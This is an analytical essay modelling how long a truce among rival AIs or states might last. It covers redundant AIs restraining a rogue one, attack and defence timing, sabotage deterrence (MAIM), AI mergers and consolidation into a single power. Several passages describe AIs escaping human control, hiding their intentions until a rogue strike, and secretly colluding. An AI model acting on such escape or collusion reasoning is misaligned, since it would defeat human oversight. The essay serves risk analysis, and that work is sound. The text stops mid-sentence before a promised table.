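Agents also differ in strength, and one that is much weaker than the defector may be no help in stopping it. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, a blog post about keeping many AIs so that they can restrain one another, assigns each AI a random level of capability and a probability p of trying to escape human control. An attempt succeeds if the AI's capability is at least as great as the capability the others can use against it.

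If the other AIs can't combine their strength at all, the strongest AI is unstoppable, and the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that this AI turns against humans. Adding more AIs doesn't reduce that chance, and it increases it if more capable AIs are harder to align, because the strongest member of a larger group tends to be stronger. If the others can combine their strength perfectly, the strongest AI has to be stronger than all of them together to succeed, which in most cases becomes less likely as the group grows.

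The post's main model lies between these extremes. When M AIs work together, their combined capability is the sum of their separate capabilities divided by M^c, where c measures how inefficient collaboration is. At c = 0 they combine perfectly, and at c = 1 or above there is no point in working together. The model then multiplies the result by a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. According to the post, a is probably below 1 because a rogue AI can hide its intentions until the best moment.

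If all the AIs are equally capable, M of them can stop a rogue when a × M^(1−c) is greater than 1. At c = 0.5 and a = 0.37, the middle of the post's assumed ranges, that takes eight helpers, so a rogue could escape unless the group had at least nine members. If c is 0.75 instead, it takes 55 helpers. The number needed for safety therefore depends heavily on how well rivals cooperate in an emergency, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

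The post then simulates AIs with unequal capabilities. Early on, before they have diverged much, its 95% upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 0.15 with ten AIs and no more than 0.01 with 200. A single unrestrained AI causes a catastrophe with probability p. The post assumes that p averages 5% and has a long upper tail, which gives a 95% bound of about 0.15 for one AI. By this measure, ten AIs are no safer than one, although 200 are much safer.

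The protection also weakens with time. If each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, small differences in luck grow into large differences in strength. In the post's early scenario, an AI one standard deviation above the middle of the group is 2.7 times as capable as the middle one. In the later scenario, the ratio is about 24, and the strongest AI can outweigh many others. A risk above 10% is then quite likely even with 200 AIs. The post still recommends redundancy while superhuman AI is new, but predicts that its value will fall, perhaps quickly.

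These figures all come from the author's guesses about p, c and a, and the model leaves out rogue AIs that secretly help one another. The more robust result is that q depends on how evenly power is spread. A hundred agents offer less protection than five equal ones if one of the hundred has more than half the total strength.

### Whether the guards have time

Even strong and willing rivals cannot stop an attack that is over before they are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this problem with their Lag-Attack-Defense model, in which one AGI starts developing before another. Lag is how far the follower is behind the leader. Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is capable of one, and defence time is how long the follower needs to prepare its defences once it reaches the same stage.

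If both AGIs take a time T to develop, the leader can attack at T + attack time. The follower is safe from lag + T + defence time. T appears in both, so it cancels out, and the leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

A follower that can prepare a defence twice as fast as the leader can prepare an attack may still lose because it started late. If the attack takes ten days to prepare, the defence takes five and the follower starts a week after the leader, the defence will be ready two days after the attack.

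Nobody knows these times, but rough beliefs about them are enough to estimate the leader's chance of winning. The leader is certain to win if the attack time is shorter than the lag or shorter than the defence time. In one of the paper's examples, someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. With reasonable probabilities for that person's beliefs, the leader's chance of winning is at least 92%.

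Another set of examples treats the three times as normally distributed. If the unit is a day, the leader is almost certain to win with an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, its chance is about 0.3%. That chance can rise abruptly as the lag grows. If only the lag changes in the second example, the leader's chance is 50% at 27 days and 97% at 35 days, which is 20 days more than the original lag.

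Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attackers have the advantage. When both sides spend little on looking for weaknesses in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. The balance may shift towards defence when the defender can afford to find and fix nearly every weakness. A truce would therefore be more likely to hold among rich, mature AI systems than among new ones.

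Extra agents improve the defenders' chances in this model. An attacker that wants to rule alone has to beat every rival, and dividing its resources among them slows each attack. More projects also mean shorter gaps between them. If N projects finish at random times within a year, the average gap between the first and second is 12/(N + 1) months, which is four months for two projects and about one month for ten.

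If the leader has a 92% chance of beating each rival and the contests are independent, its chance of beating all of them falls from 92% with one rival to 47% with nine. The selfish AI in Saklakov's calculation needed better than a 51% chance of success if failure would leave it with nothing, so it would attack one rival but not nine. More rivals could therefore reduce λ as well as raise q. An AGI that isn't sure whether it is the leader has a further reason to hold back, because it might be destroyed while preparing its attack. But the drop to 47% depends on the contests being independent. If all nine rivals share a weakness, one attack could defeat them all, and the chance of success would stay at 92%.

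Rivals can also stop an attacker from winning without preserving the truce. In the model, an attacker that disables eight of its nine rivals has failed because it doesn't rule alone, but the truce has still failed for those eight rivals and any humans nearby. The model gives good reasons to think that a larger number of AGIs makes a single ruler less likely, but much weaker reasons to think that they will remain at peace.

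Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model doesn't include a truce, because they assume that AGIs don't bargain and that each decides only once. They justify the first assumption by arguing that a leader would still gain from attacking after the follower had made concessions, so the follower has no reason to make any. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might change this. If they are right about the general case, a truce can last only where the leader expects an attack to fail or to do it more harm than good.

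### Pre-emptive sabotage between states

Governments could try to solve the problem of time by acting before an attack is ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff between major powers that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals sabotage the project, so a state that expects this response has little reason to try. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and fire missiles at data centres as a last resort.

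The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM relies on disabling a project in advance rather than on revenge, so it can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can build a system that is easier to verify. In the containment formula, MAIM is an attempt to make r so high that a single capable rival is enough to stop a defector.

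Rivals can stop a defector only if they detect its project in time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI development with a nuclear launch, which is sudden, visible and easy to trace. AI progress comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and some of it may happen in hidden or scattered facilities. The history of false alarms suggests that nuclear launches are somewhat harder to identify than this comparison implies, but early-warning officers at least know what a missile is, while nobody can say exactly what a dangerous AI project looks like.

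A country could suspect a rival of defecting when it hasn't, or miss a real defection. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design that needs few chips. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending much less than its American competitors. American intelligence would also have to follow several Chinese companies, while China would have to follow at least a dozen American ones. This spying could itself provoke a crisis, because a spy who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

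Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the power grid to find out. This is a fair defence of vague threats against an opponent that wants to avoid a fight, but it does less to address false alarms. A rival that can't see clearly what others are doing may attack an innocent project, whatever the cause of the poor visibility.

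The two sides also disagree about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research entirely on their own, as grounds for sabotage. They cite projections that such a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the process could plausibly move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. A government that needs two months to detect a project, agree on a response and carry it out could act in time if the recursion took a year, but would be too slow if it took three weeks. MIRI would therefore set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

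Sabotage may also fail to stop a project it hits. MIRI says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the strategy games that the analysis describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other without nuclear weapons. A state that completed its superintelligence in time could prevent the attack altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's projects are much more fragile, because they depend on huge data centres that are hard to bury and on a few suppliers of chips.

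Delaying a defection is still useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently, but notes that mutual sabotage would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. If a truce has to last only until states build a better arrangement, several six-month delays might be enough. But if the truce has to be permanent and a defection is attempted again every six months, the guards will eventually miss one.

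In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out sabotage serious enough to cause a six-month delay, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that China's sabotage would make the United States back down. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

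### Sabotage with more than two parties

Most of this debate concerns two countries. MIRI explicitly leaves third parties out of its analysis, and Delaney applies the logic to one pair of rivals at a time. A third state would be another possible saboteur, which should make a lone bid for dominance harder. It might also have different reasons for attacking. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, mentions Russia, which has a weak AI industry and would lose little if sabotage slowed everyone down. Hendrycks and Khoja add that such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

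When any state can strike on its own judgement, the most nervous one decides when the striking starts. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with sabotage as the action that somebody wrongly believes to be justified. Each of N states watches N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1) opportunities for one state to misjudge another. If f is the yearly rate at which one state wrongly attacks another, and each such attack ends the truce, then

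H = Nλ(1 − q) + N(N − 1)f

If f is 0.1% a year, λ is 1% and each guard has a 30% chance of stopping a real defector, H is 1.6% with two states, 3.2% with five and 9.4% with ten. The ten states stop nearly every real defection, but they are hardly safer than ten states that never interfere with one another, for which H is 10%. For ten states to be safer than two, f would have to be below about 0.011%, or one mistaken attack in roughly 9,000 years for each state watching another. The real requirement could be less strict because limited sabotage might not always end the truce, which is one reason to start with mild measures.

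A state with better information will catch more real defections and attack fewer innocent projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. It suggests more monitoring, along with limits on AI infrastructure so that any state breaking out would need longer to reach a dangerous capability. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this corresponds to a longer attack time. The same measures would give a worried government time to check whether an alarm is real.

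Mazarr would rather remove the threat of pre-emptive attack, which, according to an earlier RAND essay, could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would rely instead on staying roughly level, spreading out and protecting their own systems, and being able to retaliate. This could bring f close to zero, but it gives up the chance to stop a dangerous project early. Mazarr accepts that loss because of an expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one side can defeat everyone else. If there is such a moment, a state that has kept its promise may have no chance to retaliate.

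## The view that the number of parties must fall

Nobody knows how to make an agent perfectly reliable, and even good guards miss some defections. That leaves N as the term to reduce in the formula H = Nλ(1 − q). Even if λ and q stay the same, reducing a group from five agents to two cuts the aggregate hazard by 60%. The risk between pairs falls by 90%, because the number of pairs drops from ten to one.

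Lowering λ by 60% would be difficult because five rival organisations would each need better sensors, safeguards and intentions, and would have to convince rivals from whom they keep secrets that they had made these improvements. The case for consolidation (reducing the number of independent parties) also gets stronger the longer the truce has to last, because even a truce between two parties eventually fails if the hazard is constant, and only consolidation to a single party removes the rivalry.

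### Merger, pooling and conquest

Two AI systems could agree to become one. The LessWrong page *Values handshakes* quotes a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander in which one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they both rewrite themselves as the same successor, which pursues a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Neither AI risks losing everything, and the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits better.

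Two AIs that merge would have to negotiate over how to measure success as well as over how much weight each one's goals receive. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to an AI mailing list, Wei Dai describes the successor as an AI that maximises a weighted average of the two original AIs' utility functions, the scores they give to possible outcomes. If one score counts paperclips, the other counts thumbtacks, and both items take the same amount of metal, a successor that gives paperclips 60% of the weight will make no thumbtacks, because each unit of metal scores 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack. The weighted average produces a 60–40 split if each AI's score grows with the logarithm of the resources devoted to its goal, so that each doubling adds the same amount to the score.

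Wei Dai compares the choice to the one two companies face when deciding whether to merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and employees to act in the owners' interest. An AI built to pursue the agreed goal might not have that difficulty, which would make merging more attractive to AIs than it is to companies.

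Each AI would still need to know that the other had handed over everything and hadn't kept a hidden copy of itself. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen expects advanced AIs to worry about whether their successors will share their values, and doubts that AIs of very unequal power would manage to cooperate. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, two AIs first join forces by mixing hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout one Chinese company, so that neither can seize power alone. The story's three AIs design Consensus-1 together, but they aren't entirely confident that it has the goals they intended.

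A merger can also end the rivalry between AIs at the expense of humans. Many governments in the story accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, and the Chinese government later falls. Among humans, the United States and its allies benefit, because the AI that represents them took part in the negotiations.

Governments could instead remain separate and pool only the dangerous technology. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The new organisation's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. All members would ban training frontier models, the most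 advanced AI systems, outside the joint project.

The project would pay one or more existing companies to build AGI, and might fund training runs three to ten times larger than otherwise. Forethought, a research organisation, hopes this would give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose their AI-related trade with the project. Forethought would encourage China to join but assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder, so the plan could easily produce two blocs instead of a single party.

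The number of parties could fall through conquest, which needs no agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might come to rule the world. If its AGI rapidly improved into a superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. According to the note, a private company is less likely than a government to get that far, because its own government could see what was happening and take it over.

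### The limit of one decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It might be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents with different aims, as a democracy does. Consolidation therefore only has to reduce the number of governments or AIs that can break the truce, not the total number.

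One of Bostrom's examples is a moral code that works without a ruler and requires its followers to favour each other. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check on one another, the rest have a selfish reason to join. This is close to the view that rivals can stop a lone defector, because the aggregate hazard is zero both in a group whose guards always succeed and in a group that has merged completely.

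Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. We can infer little from that trend about how dangerous the last step, to a singleton, would be. To judge that danger, it helps to calculate the risks of consolidation and of a truce together.

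### How long consolidation takes to pay off

Consolidation replaces a risk that returns every year with risks that arise once. Let u be the probability that the sole remaining power is hostile, and w the probability that the transition goes wrong, for example by starting a war. Suppose for now that if neither happens, the sole power stays safe forever. Consolidation then has a probability of (1 − u)(1 − w) of ending well, whatever the time horizon. A truce among N agents lasts for T years with probability e^(−NλT). The two are equal when

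T = −ln[(1 − u)(1 − w)]/(Nλ)

The truce is more likely to be intact than consolidation is to have ended well before this break-even time, and less likely afterward.

If u and w are both 10%, consolidation has an 81% chance of ending well. A truce among five agents, each with a hazard rate of 1% a year, has the same chance of lasting about 4 years, so consolidation has better odds over any longer period. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a sole ruler has a 10% chance of being aligned, so u is 90%. With that u and a w of zero, the break-even time is about 46 years.

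| u | w | Chance that consolidation ends well | Break-even against 2 agents | Against 5 agents | Against 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 11 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 40 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 115 years | 46 years | 23 years |

Containment makes the truce more competitive. If the guards stop 80% of defections, every break-even time in the table becomes five times as long, and the times for five agents rise to 21, 80 and 230 years.

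If the hazard is constant, consolidation has better odds than the truce over a long enough period, even if its chance of ending well is tiny. That chance stays fixed, while the truce's chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero. Even a plan with a one in a million chance of success would have better odds than the five-agent truce after 276 years. This is a weak argument for such a plan, because the truce's chance of surviving that long is also only about one in a million.

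The formula also omits the good years before the truce fails. A truce that breaks down in year 30 still provides 30 years of peace, whereas a sole power that is hostile from the start provides none. Someone maximising the expected number of good years should therefore prefer consolidation only over a longer horizon. The break-even horizon rises from 4 years to about 9 if consolidation has an 81% chance of success, and from 46 years to 200 if it has a 10% chance. In the second case, the five-agent truce lasts 20 years on average, and a 10% chance of 200 good years gives the same expected number.

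### What changes if the hazard falls

If the members of a truce become more reliable over time, consolidation may never become the safer option. Suppose that each of five agents starts with a 1% annual risk of breaking the truce, and that this hazard rate halves every ten years. Their cumulative hazard over all future time is then about 0.72, which gives the truce a 49% chance of lasting forever. A consolidation plan with an 81% chance of success is still safer than the truce over horizons longer than about 5 years, but a plan with a 45% or 10% chance never is. If the hazard halves every two years instead, the truce has an 87% chance of lasting forever, and even the 81% plan is worse over every horizon.

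Consolidation can also be postponed. With five agents at a constant 1%, a year's delay lowers the chance that the truce lasts until the attempt by about 5%. Waiting improves the overall odds if the attempt's chance of success rises during that year by slightly more than 5% of its current value. A plan with an 81% chance would have to reach 85%, which might be hard, but one with a 10% chance would only have to reach about 10.5%. When nobody has a trustworthy candidate for sole power, research into making one trustworthy is therefore likely to be worth a delay, provided that consolidation will still be possible afterward. Forethought's pooling plan, for example, depends partly on a few countries controlling the supply of advanced chips, which may not last.

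### Whether the attempt would start a war

An attempt to leave only one power standing gives the others a reason to attack while they still can. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. They reply that if the advantage would be decisive, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could destroy their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two countries might sabotage the project, as in MAIM, or even use tactical nuclear weapons and hope that the war stayed limited.

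Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the racing state to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, might not know about the project, or might believe they could still win the race. But the argument for racing depends on states understanding what superintelligence means, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If the rivals have a real chance of winning, the racing state can't count on becoming the sole power.

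The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a small version of this. In November, the American president moves most of one company's computing power to another in order to catch up with China. In December, Iranian drones strike one of the enlarged company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The transfer makes the company a more obvious target, though two of the AIs have also been stirring up the hostility.

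The danger can be large even if the transition is short. If the hazard triples for two years while five agents consolidate, the chance of a breakdown in those years rises from about 10% to 26%. With u at 10%, the break-even time is then 8 years, compared with 2 years for a transition without risk.

Supporters of consolidation can reply that this is mainly an argument against conquest. A pooling plan can offer outsiders money, technology and guarantees. Forethought wants such offers because the prospect of a world government could lead outsiders to steal models, neglect safety or attack. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous too. But outsiders have to believe the guarantees, and a project that might soon be able to disarm the outsiders will struggle to offer credible ones.

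Katzke and Futerman favour a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. They think each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the others to, so inspections might remove the reason to race. If they are right, states could reduce λ without reducing N, and there would be less need for consolidation.

### Whether fewer parties have more reason to attack

With only two parties left, one successful attack wins everything. If this raises each party's defection rate, λ, consolidation could fail to reduce the hazard. Going from five parties to two makes the truce safer only if λ stays below 2.5 times its old value. Going from three to two, the limit is 1.5 times.

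A simple model suggests that the temptation can move in either direction. Suppose that N equally rich agents value resources in proportion to the amount, and that an attacker has a probability p of beating each rival, independently of the others. An attacker that defeats them all ends up with N times what it had, and it does so with probability p^(N−1). If failure leaves it with nothing, an attack multiplies its expected resources by

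N × p^(N−1)

| Chance of beating each rival | 2 parties | 3 parties | 5 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.65 |
| 92% | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

A number above 1 means that attacking pays on average. When p is 60%, attacking pays with two parties but not with five, so consolidating from five to two would create a temptation to attack. When p is 92%, attacking pays in every case but is most tempting with five parties, because each starts with a small share and has more to gain. Going from three parties to two makes attacking more tempting only if p is below 2/3. The objection is therefore strongest when rivals are evenly matched.

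Mergers may not reduce accidents, because accidents can depend more on how much dangerous equipment exists than on how many organisations own it. If five organisations with ten laboratories each merge into two with 25 each, fifty laboratories could still leak a pathogen. Each organisation's accident rate rises by a factor of 2.5, which cancels the benefit of having fewer organisations. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a similar point about theft. A single project would have fewer separate security systems for thieves to target, but if it were large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. It would also attract earlier and more serious attacks.

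### Rivalry inside a merged body

Rivals that form a joint institution may still need a truce within it. According to Forethought, teams within a single project might race one another. The governments that own the project might also fight over it. Forethought's later Intelsat-style plan would give the United States half the data centres and 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, so the plan includes protection against the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

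The leaders of all nine founding members would have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and give each founder one part. Decrypting the weights would require two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, as would major decisions, such as what values to give the AI.

These locks may matter more than the fall in the number of parties, because they would protect the truce even if nine governments with separate interests remained. If nine governments each owned an AGI and each had a 1% chance a year of breaking the truce, the annual risk would be 8.6%. If breaking it required six of them to act together, and each decided independently, the risk would be less than one in ten billion. Allied governments influence one another, so the real risk would be much higher, but it could still be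 far below 8.6%.

The arrangement lasts only while its technical locks work. A government that seized a data centre might be able to use an AI already running there without decrypting the stored copy, unless another founder used its kill switch in time. In a 2024 note, Forethought considered what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and found no plan that seemed close to robust enough.

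Pooling can also end without any betrayal. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. This did no great harm in the case of satellites, but a pooled AGI project that ended the same way would bring back the rivals it was supposed to replace, possibly with much more powerful technology.

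### Whether anyone could correct the last ruler

When one state is badly governed, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or give its people a better example to follow. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have no such neighbours. Surveillance and other security technology might also protect it from its own population, which could make it permanent.

The break-even formula assumed that a sole power that begins well stays well. If the sole power has a hazard rate of its own, consolidation reduces the hazard only by the difference between Nλ and that rate. If that rate is 1% a year and the alternative is five agents at 1% each, the two break-even times rise from about 4 and 46 years to about 5 and 58. If the sole power's rate is 5%, the same as for the whole group, consolidation never breaks even. A ruler whom nobody can challenge might well have a higher rate than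 any one member of a truce.

Forethought concluded in a 2024 note that combining Western AGI projects into one would probably be harmful because it would concentrate so much power, though it considered the question very unclear. Its 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project over the other feasible options. The main difference is that several governments would share control, so the others could resist if one became authoritarian. A good singleton could also preserve different societies inside itself, as Bostrom suggests, so that a single mistake would be less likely to spread everywhere.

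Forethought would also make the first arrangement temporary. Its draft treaty requires members to agree on a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This deadline is useful only if members keep enough power of their own to enforce it, so they can rely on it less as the project eliminates rival centres of power.

### Why three to two differs from two to one

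In the simplest formula, going from three parties to two removes one agent's worth of hazard, and so does going from two to one. Containment makes the two steps very different, because going from three to two also removes a rival that could stop a defector. If λ is 1% and each rival has a 30% chance of stopping a defector, that step lowers the aggregate hazard only from 1.47% a year to 1.40%. At that rate, it would take about 150 years to offset a 10% chance of the merger going wrong.

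Going from two parties to one removes the whole 1.40% annual risk. If the transition has a 10% chance of going wrong and the sole power has a 10% chance of being hostile, the break-even time is only 15 years. If the chance of hostility is 90%, the break-even time rises to 172 years. The last step offers much more, but only to people who have good reason to trust whoever will be left. Two parties can still restrain each other, and if one turns against humans, the other might help them. Once only one party is left, a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

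Whether the number of parties stops falling at two also depends on who merges. If two of three equally strong parties combine, the third has a reason to strike before the merger is complete, because afterwards it will face an opponent twice as strong that may be able to conquer it. A merger of two weaker parties against a stronger one can instead make the sides more equal. In the AI Futures Project's story, the two American companies falling behind the leader decide to combine to catch up.

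## Do agents defect independently or together?

Merging five parties into two cuts the aggregate hazard by 60% only if each party would have defected for reasons of its own. If all five are copies of one AI model, and only a flaw they share could make them defect, they will break the truce together or not at all, so the risk is the same with five copies as with one. How much N matters therefore depends on how independent the agents are, and most real groups are probably between these two cases.

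### The common-shock model

Safety engineers install duplicate pumps and sensors so that one can work when another fails, but a duplicate doesn't help if the same cause disables both. In their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the usual way of calculating this risk to K. N. Fleming in 1975. Fleming split each part's failure rate into a share from causes that affect only that part and a share from causes that hit every part at once.

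For a truce, let c be the share of each agent's hazard that comes from a common shock, meaning one cause that makes all the agents defect at the same time. A bug in warning software that they all use could do this, and so could the discovery of a weapon that makes attacking worthwhile for everyone. The rest of the hazard, (1 − c)λ, is separate for each agent and counts N times, but the shock counts only once:

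H = cλ + N(1 − c)λ

With ten agents and λ at 1% a year, raising c from 0 to 0.9 lowers H from 10% to 1.9% a year. The chance of a truce lasting 50 years then rises from 0.7% to 39%.

Each additional agent adds only (1 − c)λ to the hazard. At c = 0.9, going from five agents to two lowers H from 1.4% to 1.1%, a reduction that hardly justifies a serious risk of war. The number of agents still matters when it is large, since H would be 10.9% with a hundred agents at the same c.

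The ten agents commit an average of one defection every ten years, both at c = 0 and at c = 0.9. At c = 0 the defections come one at a time, and the chance that all ten agents defect in the same year is practically zero. At c = 0.9, nine tenths of the defections come in mass defections, in which all ten agents defect together, and these happen about once every 111 years. Correlation therefore lowers the chance of at least one defection in a given year but greatly raises the chance that every agent defects.

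If each agent's chance of defecting stays the same, a tendency to defect together lowers the risk when one agent can break the truce alone, for example with an engineered virus, but raises it when breaking the truce takes several agents. In Forethought's pooling plan, six of nine governments would have to act together. If each had a 1% chance of defecting in a given year, independently of the others, the annual risk would be less than one in ten billion. If even a hundredth of that 1% came from a shock that made all nine defect at once, the risk would be about one in 10,000, more than a million times higher.

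### Guards who defect too

Containment works only on the separate defections, because a common shock turns the guards into defectors as well. If guards stop a separate defection with probability q, the hazard is

H = cλ + N(1 − c)λ(1 − q)

For ten agents with λ at 1% a year, this gives:

| Share of hazard from common shocks (c) | H with no containment | H if guards stop 90% | H if guards stop 99% |
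|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1% | 0.55% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 1% | 0.91% |

Correlation between defections lowers the risk when the guards are poor and raises it when they are good. It makes no difference when N(1 − q) equals 1, which for ten agents means that the guards stop 90% of separate defections. Correlation therefore weakens the argument that more rivals must mean much more danger, but it also removes the guards that the protective view relies on.

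Adding guards can't bring H below cλ. In the earlier example, ten agents that each had a 30% chance of stopping a defector had an aggregate hazard of 0.4%. If half of each agent's hazard comes from common shocks, the aggregate hazard rises to 0.7%, and extra guards can't reduce it below 0.5%. But this remaining risk doesn't grow with the size of the group, whereas the risk from a weapon that nobody can stop does, because any member might use it.

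Even a small c can account for most of the danger in a well-protected system. One industrial checklist that Rausand and Lundteigen describe gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and an older one gives 30% for equipment with the worst rating on every question. By their formula, two sensors that each fail at a rate of 2% a year and are tested annually are both out of action about 0.013% of the time if their failures are independent. If 10% of failures have a common cause, the figure is 0.11%, about eight times as high. When the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, assesses a fault at a plant, the increased potential for common-cause failure is also often a substantial part of the risk.

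Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is whatever the parts have in common that exposes them all to that cause. Coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Fixing root causes reduces separate failures as well. Diversity among the parts reduces the coupling, but it makes a system more complex and maintenance mistakes more likely. Under a truce, rivals might agree to use different early-warning systems, so that a single bug couldn't give them all a false warning of attack.

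### A compliance rate that all agents share

Agents can also resemble one another without any sudden shock. If developers train them in similar ways, the agents may all be similarly reliable, though nobody may know how reliable that is.

Suppose that every agent has the same chance of complying for a year, and that this rate is unknown but averages 99%. The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and Beta(9.9, 0.1) has the right average. Under this distribution, the agents are probably excellent, with about a two in three chance that the rate is above 99.9%, but there is a 2.4% chance that it is below 90%.

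The first agent complies with probability 9.9/10. If it does, that is some evidence that this kind of agent is reliable, so the probability for the second is 10.9/11, or 99.1%. After 99 agents have complied, the probability for the hundredth is 99.9%. The chance that all N comply is the product of these terms:

| Number of agents | All comply, if independent at 99% | All comply, if they share an unknown rate |
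|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 63% |

A shared rate makes a large group much more likely to get through the year without any defection, but it also makes many defections far more likely. The chance that at least ten of a hundred agents defect is 2.8% with a shared rate, compared with about one in 13 million if they defect independently.

Evidence about one agent is also evidence about the rest. If the first agent defects, the expected compliance rate of the others falls from 99% to 90%. Inspectors who caught one agent preparing an attack would have good reason to check every agent of the same kind, and rivals might have good reason to fear them all. But thorough tests of a few agents could also reveal a lot about a group of a thousand.

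### What a record of peace reveals

A long peace provides the same kind of evidence. Suppose that all N agents have the same constant hazard rate, but that observers don't know what it is. They describe their uncertainty with a Gamma(a, b) distribution, which covers all positive rates and has an average of a/b. If the truce survives for t years, the observers have seen Nt agent-years without a defection, and their distribution becomes Gamma(a, b + Nt). The aggregate hazard they expect is then

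H(t) = aN/(b + Nt)

This falls with time and approaches a/t. The probability that the truce lasts until time t is

S(t) = (b/(b + Nt))^a

and this still goes to zero. With a = 1 and b = 100, the average rate is 1% a year, and five agents give these results:

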